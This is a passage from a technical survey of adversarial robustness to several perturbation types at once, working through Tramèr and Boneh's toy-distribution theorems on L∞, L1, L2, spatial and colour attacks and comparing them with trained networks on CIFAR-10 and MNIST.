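The proof combines the sparse half of one example with the dense half of another. The result is a realistic attacked input only if the two halves are independent given the label. The dense features may be correlated with one another, provided the correlations are the same for every value of y and x0. Subtracting 2ηy from each dense feature then still produces exactly the distribution for the opposite label.

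The theorem fails if the correlations depend on x0. For example, suppose the dense features form 5,000 pairs. When x0 is +1, the two features in a pair have correlation 0.2 in the first 2,500 pairs and −0.2 in the rest. These signs swap when x0 is −1. Each dense feature still has mean yη and variance 1, and the correlations cancel out in the variance of the dense sum, so the sign of that sum is still right on 97.7% of clean inputs.

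But a defender can now recover x0 from the dense half. The defender multiplies the two features in each pair, adds up the products for the first 2,500 pairs and subtracts the products for the rest. The result has mean 1,000x0 and a standard deviation of about 72, so its sign, which we call t, almost always equals the original x0.

Neither fixed attack affects t, because a constant shift changes the means of the dense features but not their correlations, and flipping x0 leaves the dense half unchanged. Among attacks aimed directly at t, the worst L∞ change moves the result about 318 out of 1,000 towards zero, and the worst L1 change moves it about 8. A classifier that outputs t therefore has a union accuracy of about 97.7%. If the halves were independent, the same budget would limit it to 50%. After an L1 attack, t and x0 also disagree, which shows that someone has tampered with x0.

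Real images have a lot of this kind of structure, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A large change to one pixel can therefore stand out from its surroundings, unlike a change to x0 in the toy task.

### Limits on the values a feature can take

In the toy task a feature can be any real number, while a pixel has a lowest and a highest value. Such limits might interfere with the fixed L∞ attack, but not with the fixed L1 attack, which only swaps +1 and −1.

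Suppose a sensor cuts off every dense feature at −2 and +2. In a positive example, about 240 of the 10,000 features are then at +2. Subtracting 0.04 from all of them would leave about 240 features at exactly 1.96 and none at +2, which would reveal the attack. A more careful attacker leaves each of these features at +2 with a probability of about 91% and otherwise lowers it by a random amount of at most 0.04. Features that would fall below −2 stop there. With suitable probabilities, the dense features get exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label, and none moves by more than 0.04. Theorem 1 therefore still holds.

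Gaps between a feature's possible values affect the result much more than limits on its range. Suppose each dense feature is +1 with probability (1 + yη)/2 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is still yη and its variance is almost exactly 1, so the dense sum predicts the label about as well as before. An L∞ attacker can only change +1 to about 0.96, and the defender undoes this by taking the sign of every feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the sign of at most two dense features, which hardly affects the sum. The resulting classifier has a union accuracy above 97%.

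The handwritten digits in MNIST come close to this case. Tramèr and Boneh note that most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, and that rounding them is an effective defence against L∞ attacks.

Limits on feature values can also weaken an L1 attacker whose budget is larger than the range of a feature. Without limits, no linear classifier can have a union accuracy above 50% at an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and an L1 budget of 3, because the L1 attacker can change x0 by the full 3. If x0 has to stay between −1 and 1, the attacker can change it by at most 2. The linear classifier 150x0 + dense sum then has a union accuracy of about 66%, almost as good as the nonlinear classifier that takes the sign of x0. Similarly, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 1, so an attacker has to change at least 12 of them to use an L1 budget of 12.

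### Telling the attacks apart

A defender who knew which attack was used could rely on x0 after an L∞ attack and on the dense sum after an L1 attack. On the toy distribution, the defender cannot tell from the altered input which one it was, because both attacks produce the same mismatched inputs equally often.

One change alters 10,000 features by 0.04 each, while the other alters a single feature by 2. But the classifier receives only the sum of the original input and the change, and cannot separate the two.

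Maini and colleagues could prove that attack types are distinguishable on their own toy task only because that task differs from this one in its data, its budgets or the attacks it allows. Their defence, PROTECTOR, uses one network to guess the type of perturbation, then passes the input to a classifier trained specifically against that type. They argue that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a change has to mislead both the first network and the classifier.

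A small version of this defence in the running example shows when the trade-off exists. The usual L∞ attack on a linear classifier moves every feature with a nonzero weight. Against the best clean classifier, 94x0 + dense sum, it subtracts 0.04y from x0 as well as from the dense features, so x0 ends up 0.04 away from +1 or −1. The defender can use this trace:

- If x0 differs from +1 or −1 by a small amount, up to 0.04, assume an L∞ attack and answer with the sign of x0.
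- Otherwise, answer with the sign of the dense sum.

This rule classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly, both under the usual L∞ attack and when an L1 attacker subtracts 2y from x0. But the fixed L∞ attack from the proof leaves x0 unchanged. The rule then relies on the dense sum, which the attacker has reversed, and its accuracy falls to 2.3%.

The attacker can hide the trace by leaving x0 unchanged, and the attack remains almost as effective. Against the best clean classifier, this raises the accuracy under attack only from 13.3% to 14.1%. The attacker faces a real trade-off only if every change strong enough to fool the final classifier also reveals its type. The toy distribution at full budget is the extreme case in which a change can fool the classifier without revealing its type.

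On real images, the type of attack seems to be detectable. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues found that PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% against the union of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. They also reported large gains against a wider set that included spatial and colour changes. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) describes a similar design, in which a gate combines several networks, each trained against one type of perturbation or on clean images. Both designs depend on choosing the right network while under attack.

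That choice can be hard even when attackers make no effort to hide. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) trained a network to name the attack from the altered image alone. The network struggled, and in particular it failed to recognise unattacked images. The paper then introduced a method that first isolates the perturbation from the image, which is impossible in the toy task. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) treats the related problem of naming the attack algorithm as an open question, and notes that very different algorithms might produce similar perturbations.

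Another approach is to detect attacks and refuse to answer. *KoALA* (2025) presents a detector that combines a measure sensitive to small changes in many places with one sensitive to large changes in a few, the same division as between L∞ and L1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 81% of the adversarial inputs, and 94% of the inputs it flagged were adversarial. But refusing to answer does not raise robust accuracy, and detection results are difficult to check. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) attributes this difficulty partly to a lack of strong evaluation guidelines and benchmarks like those for robust classifiers.

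### When an attack changes the apparent class

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it equals y, the label drawn before the attack, however the attack changes the input. On the toy distribution, we can calculate how strongly an input favours one label over the other by using the log-odds. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of y to the probability of −y, given the input and assuming that nobody has altered it. The sparse feature contributes log(0.977/0.023), or about 3.8, in favour of whichever label it agrees with. The dense features contribute 2η times their sum, which is 0.04 × 200 = 8 on average.

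| Typical input | From x0 | From the dense features | Total | Implied probability of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | +3.8 | +8 | +11.8 | 99.999% |
| After the fixed L∞ attack | +3.8 | −8 | −4.2 | 1.4% |
| After the fixed L1 attack | −3.8 | +8 | +4.2 | 98.6% |

So the L∞ attack usually makes the input look like a member of the other class, although it changes no feature by more than 0.04. Over the whole distribution, this happens to 85.9% of inputs under the L∞ attack and 14.1% under the L1 attack. These rates depend on p0. When p0 is about 0.9997, x0 carries as much evidence as the average dense half, and the two attacks change the apparent class about equally often.

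One can object that changes like these should not count as adversarial. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019), which also analyses normally distributed data, raises this objection to the usual definition of an adversarial example. If an altered picture of a dog looks like a cat to people, a classifier that labels it a cat has not made a mistake.

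Accepting the objection removes the conflict on the toy distribution. Suppose attackers may make only changes that leave the more probable label the same. The best clean classifier always outputs the more probable label, so these changes don't affect its answer, and its accuracy stays at 99.5% against both attacks. The same argument works for any distribution, since an attack can fool the best clean classifier only by making a wrong label more probable.

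### Label changes within real budgets

The objection matters for real images if the budgets in use are large enough to change what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a classifier's excessive sensitivity, meaning that its prediction changes when the true label does not. They, instead, used examples that exploit excessive invariance, where the prediction stays the same even though the true label changes.

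To build one automatically, they took a digit and searched the dataset for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 images by hand with an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

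| Change | Built automatically | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% | – |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both sparse and dense changes can therefore turn one digit into another. An L∞ budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST, and Tramèr and Boneh examined a network trained with that budget.

One published network was proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the alterations never changed the correct label, so a network could score well by ignoring changes that people could see. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training against larger L∞ or L1 budgets made networks worse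 at recognising when the correct label had changed.

They explained this with a variant of the toy distribution. A hidden value z is +1 or −1, and the feature x1 = z/2 alone determines the true label. A second feature, x2, is nearly unrelated to z across all possible inputs, but almost always equals z in the cleaned-up dataset. An L∞ attacker with a budget above 1/2 can push x1 past zero and change the true label. But a classifier that uses only x2 withstands every change up to 0.99 and has almost perfect robust accuracy on the dataset's labels.

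For colour photographs, the usual budgets look safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the standard budget of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also mention an ImageNet picture of a cat that came to look like a shower curtain at 16/255.

### Measuring safe and unsafe changes

A natural remedy is to replace the norm with a measure that counts every harmless change as small and every change that alters the label as large. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a perfect measure is as hard as the classification task, because a classifier that had one could label every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

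An imperfect measure may still be better than a norm. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called Projected Displacement. For each input, it uses the training data to find unsafe directions, along which a large enough change alters the true label. It rates a change by how closely it aligns with those directions. On ImageNet, low-rated changes included noise, blur and compression with large norms, while changes that altered the label had high ratings.

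In the running example, the unsafe direction for a positive input points from the centre of the positive class to the centre of the negative class, which is 4.47 away. The fixed L∞ attack covers 80% of this distance, and the fixed L1 attack covers 20%. Random noise with the same Euclidean length as the L∞ attack typically covers less than 1%. A limit on movement in this direction could therefore exclude the L∞ attack while allowing noise that changes single features far more than the attack does.

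### What the label records

The formal reply to the objection is that Theorem 1 defines the label as y, and the attack changes only the features. Whether that definition is sensible depends on what the label records.

In spam and malware detection, the label records a fact about the message or file, and the features are only evidence of that fact. A fraudulent email is still fraudulent after its sender rewrites it to resemble ordinary business correspondence. If its features then point to the wrong label, the attack has succeeded, even though the email now looks legitimate. The theorem applies to such a task as stated, provided the data satisfy its other assumptions.

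The theorem is much harder to apply to photographs, because their labels usually record what people see. If people can still name the object after either attack, they are a classifier that resists both, so the images must contain some signal that survives, like the medium features, and the two attacks are not mutually exclusive. If people can no longer name the object correctly, the original label is no longer the right standard. Theorem 1 alone therefore cannot show that robust image classification is impossible.

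Tramèr and Boneh write that distributions this simple are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of the data, which share some properties with the toy distribution. If so, the conflict comes from the features a network has learned to use, even when the image contains better ones.

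## The same argument for other pairs of attacks

The proof of Theorem 1 uses the two norms only to check that the fixed attacks stay within budget. The rest depends on which half of the input each attack reverses, so the proof works for any pair of attacks in which one can reverse the dense features and the other can reverse x0.

### Other norms

For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a change is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of its absolute entries. Flipping x0 costs 2 in every norm. Reversing the dense features changes d entries by 2η each, which costs

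(d × (2η)^p)^(1/p) = 2ηd^(1/p) = 2αd^(1/p − 1/2).

The exponent is positive when p is below 2 and negative when p is above 2. As d grows, the cost therefore rises without limit in the first case and shrinks towards zero in the second. With α = 2, the costs are:

| Norm | Flipping x0 | Reversing 10,000 dense features | Reversing 1,000,000 dense features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 400 | 4,000 |
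| L1.5 | 2 | 18.6 | 40 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| L3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| L4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| L∞ | 2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Tramèr and Boneh use these exponents to extend their theorem to dual norms Lp and Lq with p below 2 and q above 2. In the running example, an L3 attacker with a budget of 0.87 can reverse the dense features but cannot change the sign of x0, which still predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy. An L1.5 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x0 but can lower the dense sum by only about 43 out of 200, so the sum still predicts the label with 94.2% accuracy. A defender can resist either attack alone, but no classifier's average accuracy over the two exceeds 50%.

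L1.5 and L3 are dual, since 1/1.5 + 1/3 = 1. Duality makes the two exponents negatives of each other, so the perturbation sizes needed to reverse the dense features in the two norms always multiply to (2α)², which is 16 here. The proof doesn't use this fact, so it works equally well for L1.5 and L∞, which are not dual, at budgets of 2 and 0.04.

Two Lp attacks do not conflict in this way if their values of p are both below 2 or both above 2. The dense sum has a union accuracy of 94.2% against an L1 attack and an L1.5 attack, each with a budget of 2. The sign of x0 likewise resists both an L3 attack with a budget of 0.87 and an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04.

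The closer q is to 2, the more dense features the example needs. To keep the sign of x0 out of the Lq attacker's reach, the cost of reversing the dense features must be below 1, which requires

d > (2α)^(2q/(q − 2)).

For α = 2, the threshold is 16 dense features for L∞, 256 for L4, 4,096 for L3 and about a million for L2.5.

The contrast disappears for L2 attacks, because reversing the dense features takes a perturbation of size 2α however many features there are. With α = 2 that size is 4, but an L2 attacker needs only √5, or about 2.24, to set x0 to zero and erase the dense features. No classifier can therefore resist an L2 attack large enough to reverse the dense features, even if it faces no other attack.

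L2 can still conflict with L∞ on this distribution if the dense features carry a stronger signal. Suppose α is 5 and there are still 10,000 dense features. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x0, but can lower the dense sum by only two of the five standard deviations between its mean and zero, so the sum keeps 99.9% accuracy. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse the dense features but not x0. The two attacks are then mutually exclusive, but the example requires a large α, and adding more features does not change that.

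### Small rotations and translations

An attacker can also rotate an image slightly or shift it by a few pixels. These changes can be very large in every norm because they may change the value of almost every pixel.

Tramèr and Boneh include rotations and translations in the toy task by arranging the features on a two-dimensional grid and treating each rotation or translation as a rearrangement of the features. The dense features all have the same distribution, so shuffling them does not help the attacker. The attacker gains only by moving x0, and the budget N is the number of positions where x0 can end up. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

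Here x0 is normally distributed instead of two-valued. If it were always +1 or −1, a classifier could search the grid for exactly those values, so the attacker could not hide it.

Theorem 2 pairs this attack with an L∞ attack of size 2η. It states that every classifier, linear or not, has an average error of at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where O(1/√N) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N.

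The L∞ attacker reverses the dense features as before. The other attacker's task is harder because it must make a positive example look as if its x0 came from a negative one without changing any value. The proof constructs this attack in two steps.

In the first step, the attacker hides x0 by swapping it with the feature at a randomly chosen position among the N. The resulting distribution is close to a reference distribution in which every feature, including the one in x0's old place, is an ordinary dense feature. For any input, the ratio of their probability densities is an average of N terms, one for each position. Each term measures how much better the value at that position fits the distribution of x0 than that of a dense feature. Under the reference distribution each term has mean 1, so their average typically differs from 1 by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The total variation distance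 between the two distributions is therefore O(1/√N).

The second step reverses the first, but for the opposite label. If the same dense features had come with an x0 typical of −1, hiding that x0 in the same way would also have given a result within O(1/√N) of the reference distribution. The attacker can therefore treat the input as if it had arisen this way and undo the hiding. The attacker picks one of the N positions at random, favouring values that fit an x0 typical of −1, and swaps that value into x0's place. A suitable value is easy to find, since around ten of 49 dense features usually lie between −1.5 and −0.5.

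The true x0 ends up in one of the N positions, so the combined move is within budget. The model gives the attacker more freedom than a real translation would, because the attacker can choose where x0 goes separately from which feature replaces it, while a real translation fixes both at once.

After the two steps, a positive example is nearly indistinguishable from a negative one under the L∞ attack, and the total variation bound gives the theorem. (The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign where it needs a plus.)

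Tramèr and Boneh also worked out a concrete case, with α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 dense features. A defender can hold the error below 10% against either attack alone:

- Against the L∞ attack, the sign of x0 errs on at most 8% of inputs.
- Against the moves, a classifier that ignores the 49 positions and adds up the remaining features errs on at most 5%.

Yet in a numerical estimate from 100,000 samples, the average error of any single classifier was at least about 42.5%. A rough calculation gives the same figure. With 200 dense features, the first step leaves a total variation distance of about 0.065 and the second adds about 0.084, for a total of 0.149. Average accuracy is then at most 50% plus half of that total, or about 57.5%.

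The two attacks are therefore only nearly mutually exclusive by the strict definition. Quadrupling N to 196 halves the excess over 50%, to just under 4 percentage points. The moves are still easy to resist on their own, because no rearrangement changes the sum of all the features, including x0. With 200 dense features, the sign of that sum gives the correct label for 98.1% of inputs, whatever N is.

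*Can we have it all?*, by Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, replaces the worst-case perturbation with a random one. It gives the means of the dense features a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, then shifts those features cyclically by a random amount while x0 stays in place. Rotating an image about its central pixel would act similarly. For a suitable pattern, the classifier with the best clean accuracy correctly classifies at least 97% of unshifted inputs but at most 85% of shifted ones.

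They proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ under the L∞ attack has accuracy of at most δ × p0/(1 − p0) on shifted inputs. Tsipras and colleagues had derived the same bound for clean accuracy. The conflict is much weaker than in Theorem 2, because the shifts never change x0. A classifier that outputs the sign of x0 has accuracy p0 against both attacks, so the bound affects only classifiers with accuracy above p0 against one of them.

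### Moving x0 and adding noise together

Mixing L∞ and L1 changes gains an attacker nothing against a linear classifier. Theorem 4 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that mixing L∞ noise with spatial moves can help, provided that N is above 2, every weight is positive and x0 has the largest weight. A mixed attacker who uses a fraction of the spatial budget can reach only that fraction of the N positions. Swapping x0 with one particular neighbour takes 2/N of the spatial budget, or about 4% when N is 49, which leaves 96% of the L∞ budget. On some inputs that swap is the most damaging spatial move, so the attacker loses nothing by using so little of the spatial budget. The proof constructs inputs on which the mixed attack succeeds and each attack alone fails, but it does not show how common they are.

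*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) argues that dividing the budget restricts the attacker unreasonably, because people may not see noise added to a slightly rotated image. The paper's attacker moves x0 first and then uses the full L∞ budget of 2η. The paper proves that no linear classifier through the origin exceeds 50% accuracy on the toy distribution when there are at least 24 features and N is an eighth of their number.

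This is because, in the mean margin, x0 gets the weight of its new position after the move, while the L∞ attack makes the dense features' contribution negative. In the running example, x0 can outweigh that contribution only if its new position has more than 2% of the total weight. The attacker can choose any of the N positions, so every one of them would need more than 2%, which is impossible with 50 or more positions. An eighth of the features is about 1,250 positions, well above that limit.

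Rowe and colleagues point out that this result might not hold for deep networks. If x0 is normal, though, deep networks cannot do much better. An attacker who can use both attacks together can also use either one alone, so the upper bound from Theorem 2 still applies. For 1,250 positions, this bound is about 51.5% for every classifier.

### Two concentric spheres

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives an earlier construction that compares L2 with L∞ and has no sparse or dense features. It places the two classes on concentric spheres of different radii and shows that the boundary that stays as far as possible from both classes depends on the norm.

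Suppose the radii are 1 and 2 and there are 10,000 coordinates. In L2, the best boundary is the sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 away from each class. In L∞, the best boundary consists of the points equally far in that norm from both classes. One such point is the centre of a cube that rests on the north pole of the inner sphere and whose upper corners touch the outer sphere.

In 10,000 dimensions, a cube's corners are 100 times as far from its centre as its faces are, so they touch the outer sphere when the centre is only 0.017 above the pole. An L2 attacker starting at the pole can reach this boundary with a change of 0.017, compared with 0.5 for the sphere of radius 1.5. The distance to this boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of coordinates d grows.

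Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can in general be optimal in all norms. Their theorem shows only that the boundary built for L∞ is weak in L2. It does not show that every classifier has to give up robustness in one of the norms.

If we judge a boundary by the smallest change that can carry any point across it, no boundary does better than the sphere of radius 1.5 in either norm. Along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the two classes are only 0.01 apart in L∞, so no boundary can guarantee resistance to changes larger than 0.005. The sphere reaches this limit because a change with an L∞ norm below 0.005 has an L2 norm below 0.5. A boundary designed for L∞ can improve on the sphere only at points off the diagonal.

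Tramèr and Boneh mention this construction as prior work. They say the advantages of their own distribution are that it treats both classes alike and also gives results for spatial attacks.

### How much two perturbation sets overlap

In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) compare the L2 and L∞ perturbation sets without using any data. They choose budgets that give the two sets equal volume, and prove that the fraction of their volume that overlaps goes to zero as the dimension grows.

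A circle and a square with the same center and equal area share about 91% of it, but in high dimensions almost none of a cube lies inside the ball of equal volume. If the cube extends from −1 to 1 in every coordinate, the average of a random point's squared coordinates is close to 1/3, and the point lies inside the ball only if that average is below about 0.234. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, this threshold is about 18 standard deviations below the expected value.

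A defence with a guarantee against every L∞ change therefore has no guarantee against most of the L2 changes in a set of the same volume. Araujo and colleagues argue that such a defence is also unlikely to work against L2 attacks. The volumes do not support this, because an attack can fail even where the defence has no guarantee. The calculation gives the same answer for any data, even when the classes are so far apart that a simple classifier resists both attacks. So the theorem does not show that any particular classifier fails.

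### Colour changes

Colour adjustments, like rotations, can change every pixel by a large amount while leaving the object recognisable. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) analyses how resistance to colour adjustments conflicts with resistance to Lp noise. Its result concerns the gradient of a model's loss with respect to the input.

For small budgets, Lp noise raises the expected loss in proportion to the dual norm of the gradient. A slight colour change can move an image in only a few directions, so it raises the loss only through the part of the gradient that lies along them. A model can become insensitive to small colour changes by making its gradient perpendicular to all of these directions.

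The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth enough for the gradient to describe the effect of small changes.
- On some share of inputs, the gradient must keep at least a certain strength along a direction that matters for the task.
- On some share of inputs, the task direction partly overlaps with the colour directions. For L2, this means that it neither lies entirely among them nor is perpendicular to all of them.

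Under these assumptions, removing the colour sensitivity strictly increases the smallest gradient norm that satisfies the second one, because all the required strength must then come from the part of the task direction that colour changes cannot produce. For L2, if the task direction makes an angle of 30 degrees with the colour directions, the smallest possible gradient doubles in length. At 80 degrees it grows by only 1.5%, so the conflict can be negligible.

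The theorem covers only models that meet its assumptions and values of p strictly between 1 and infinity. It therefore excludes L1 and L∞ noise, although Xie and colleagues use L∞ attacks in their experiments. It also doesn't limit accuracy. A steeper gradient makes the loss rise faster under a small attack, but a model with a large enough margin can still classify every attacked image correctly.

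## How closely trained networks follow the toy model

Tramèr and Boneh caution that a conflict on such a simple distribution need not appear in real data. But they suspected that it might be common because it arises even in such a simple task, and they looked for it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### The 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size, and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The models were several copies of a wide ResNet, a standard large image classifier. One was trained against only the L∞ attack and another against only the L1 attack. Two more were trained against both attacks, one on both altered versions of every image and the other only on the version with the higher loss.

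Adversarial training needs an attack that is both strong and fast. The usual choice, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the budget. This is very slow for L1 attacks because the steepest L1 step changes only the input with the largest gradient, just as the worst L1 attack on a linear classifier targets the largest weight. Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that changes many of the inputs with the largest gradients in each step. During training, they randomly varied the share of inputs changed between the top 0.5% and the top 20%, or roughly 15 to 600 of an image's 3,072 numbers, because a fixed share led the network to overfit.

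They then attacked 1,000 test images:

| Trained on | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both versions of each image | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| The worse version of each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, a single network could match both specialists, and its union accuracy could reach 66.2%. The best network falls 5.1 points short. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 66.2% is also just one specialist's result, which better training could raise.

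The conflict between the two attacks is far milder in trained networks than in the theorem. If the attacks were mutually exclusive perturbations, no network could average more than 10% accuracy against them, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes. The last network in the table averages 64.1%. Training against either attack also raised accuracy against the other from zero.

The L1 specialist keeps most of its accuracy under the L∞ attack, while the L∞ specialist loses most of its accuracy under the L1 attack. In the toy task, each specialist fails almost completely under the other's attack. The choice of budgets may explain part of the asymmetry in trained networks. Changing every number in an image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.87, whereas an L1 attacker who concentrates the budget on eight numbers can reach 2.8.

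On real images, unlike toy inputs, the two attacks also usually succeed or fail together. For the last network, the average accuracy is 3.0 points above the union accuracy, so exactly one attack works on about 6% of the images. Both fail on 61% and both succeed on about 33%. When the toy classifier is the sign of x0, exactly one attack works on 97.7% of inputs. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

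Both networks trained against the two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so their errors appear only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh think the networks may have failed to find features that resist both attacks and memorised the training images instead. But too little training data would produce the same pattern even if such features existed.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network on two versions of each image, one altered by an L∞ attack and the other by a small rotation and translation. Rotating or translating an image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple rule could send images with black edges to a network trained only on rotations and translations, and all others to a network trained only on L∞ attacks. This combined classifier would match the two networks' average accuracy, but the network trained on both versions did not. A trained network can therefore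 fall short because of its training, whereas Theorem 1 limits every classifier.

### Mixed attacks on a trained network

Tramèr and Boneh also tried a mixed attack on the best CIFAR-10 network, alternately updating the L∞ and L1 parts of the change to each image. Accuracy was 61.1% against the union and 58.0% against the mixed attack. They describe such attacks as no stronger than the union, although this one made the network misclassify 31 more of the 1,000 images.

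By Claim 3, a linear classifier would lose nothing, while the nonlinear toy classifier that takes the sign of x0 lost about 60 points. The trained network is much closer to the linear case, which suggests it is nearly linear around most test images. This evidence is indirect, and a stronger mixed attack might find more failures.

Mixing L∞ noise with rotations and translations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. This agrees with the theory, in which such mixtures can be stronger than either attack alone even when the classifier is linear.

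### Hidden gradients on MNIST

On MNIST, the budgets were 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2, and the results look much more like the theorem:

| Trained on | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0% |
| L∞ attacks | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 attacks | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0% |
| L2 attacks | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three versions of each image | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
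| The worst version of each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The L1 specialist fails completely under L∞ attacks, and the L∞ specialist does no better under L1 attacks than an ordinary network. The best union accuracy is 52.4%, although each specialist reaches at least 71.8% against the attack it was trained on.

Tramèr and Boneh found another explanation for much of this in the first layer of the L∞ specialist. Three of its filters each have a single large weight and output zero until a pixel exceeds a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7, then respond strongly. Most MNIST pixels are 0 (black) or 1 (white). An L∞ attack of size 0.3 cannot push a black pixel above 0.3 or a white one below 0.7, so it almost never switches one of these filters on or off.

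An L1 attacker can easily push pixels across the filter's threshold of 0.3. Raising a black pixel just past it uses little more than 0.3 of the L1 budget, so a budget of 10 is enough for about 33 of the 784 pixels. But a gradient-based attack has trouble finding the right pixels, because the filter's output is flat below the threshold and its gradient is zero there. This is called gradient masking, where an attack fails because the gradient does not reveal a weakness that exists.

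Gradient-free attacks reveal gradient masking in the L∞ specialist. Its accuracy was 66.9% under Tramèr and Boneh's gradient-based L1 attack but 15.0% under a gradient-free one. For L2 attacks, the figures were 78.1% and 14.0%.

Masking also distorts training, because thresholds lower a network's loss on all three gradient-based attacks but protect it only against L∞. The network trained only on L∞ attacks had 78.1% accuracy against L2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on that attack. Against the strongest combination of L2 attacks, the L∞ network's accuracy was 11.3% and the L2 network's was 71.8%. The networks trained on all three attacks also learned thresholds. The best of them had 75.7% accuracy against L2 PGD alone, but its true L2 accuracy was at most 56.0%.

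The 52.4% union accuracy accounts for the gradient-free attacks, so gradient masking does not inflate it. It is low partly because the training method rewarded a false defence, so it is weak evidence for a conflict in the data. MNIST also fits the theorem's assumptions poorly, because a classifier can undo most of an L∞ attack by rounding the pixels.

The size of L∞ attacks might explain why the L1 and L2 specialists fail under them, but masking does not. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has a Euclidean length of 8.4, more than four times the L2 budget.

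### Union accuracy since then

Later work usually adds L2 attacks and tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Jin and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 in this way. The table compares their own method, which discourages correlations among a network's weights, with Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 strategy of training on the worst version of each image.

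| Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 2019 strategy | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Jin and colleagues | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 2019 strategy | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Jin and colleagues | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

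The newer method improves union accuracy by 3.5 points at the smaller budgets and 1.9 at the larger ones. In every row the union accuracy is almost equal to the lowest single accuracy, so nearly every image classified correctly under the most damaging attack is also classified correctly under the other two. At the larger budgets that attack is L2, which is not involved in the conflict between L∞ and L1. The union accuracy against L∞ and L1 alone must be between 37.5% and 43.4%.

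The same paper gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained against all three attacks. A network of similar design, trained against L∞ alone with the same setting of the new method, had 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.5% accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 8/255. The network trained against all three had 74.9% and 43.4%. Clean accuracy was therefore 8.0 points lower and L∞ accuracy 3.1 points lower, though other differences in training may have contributed.

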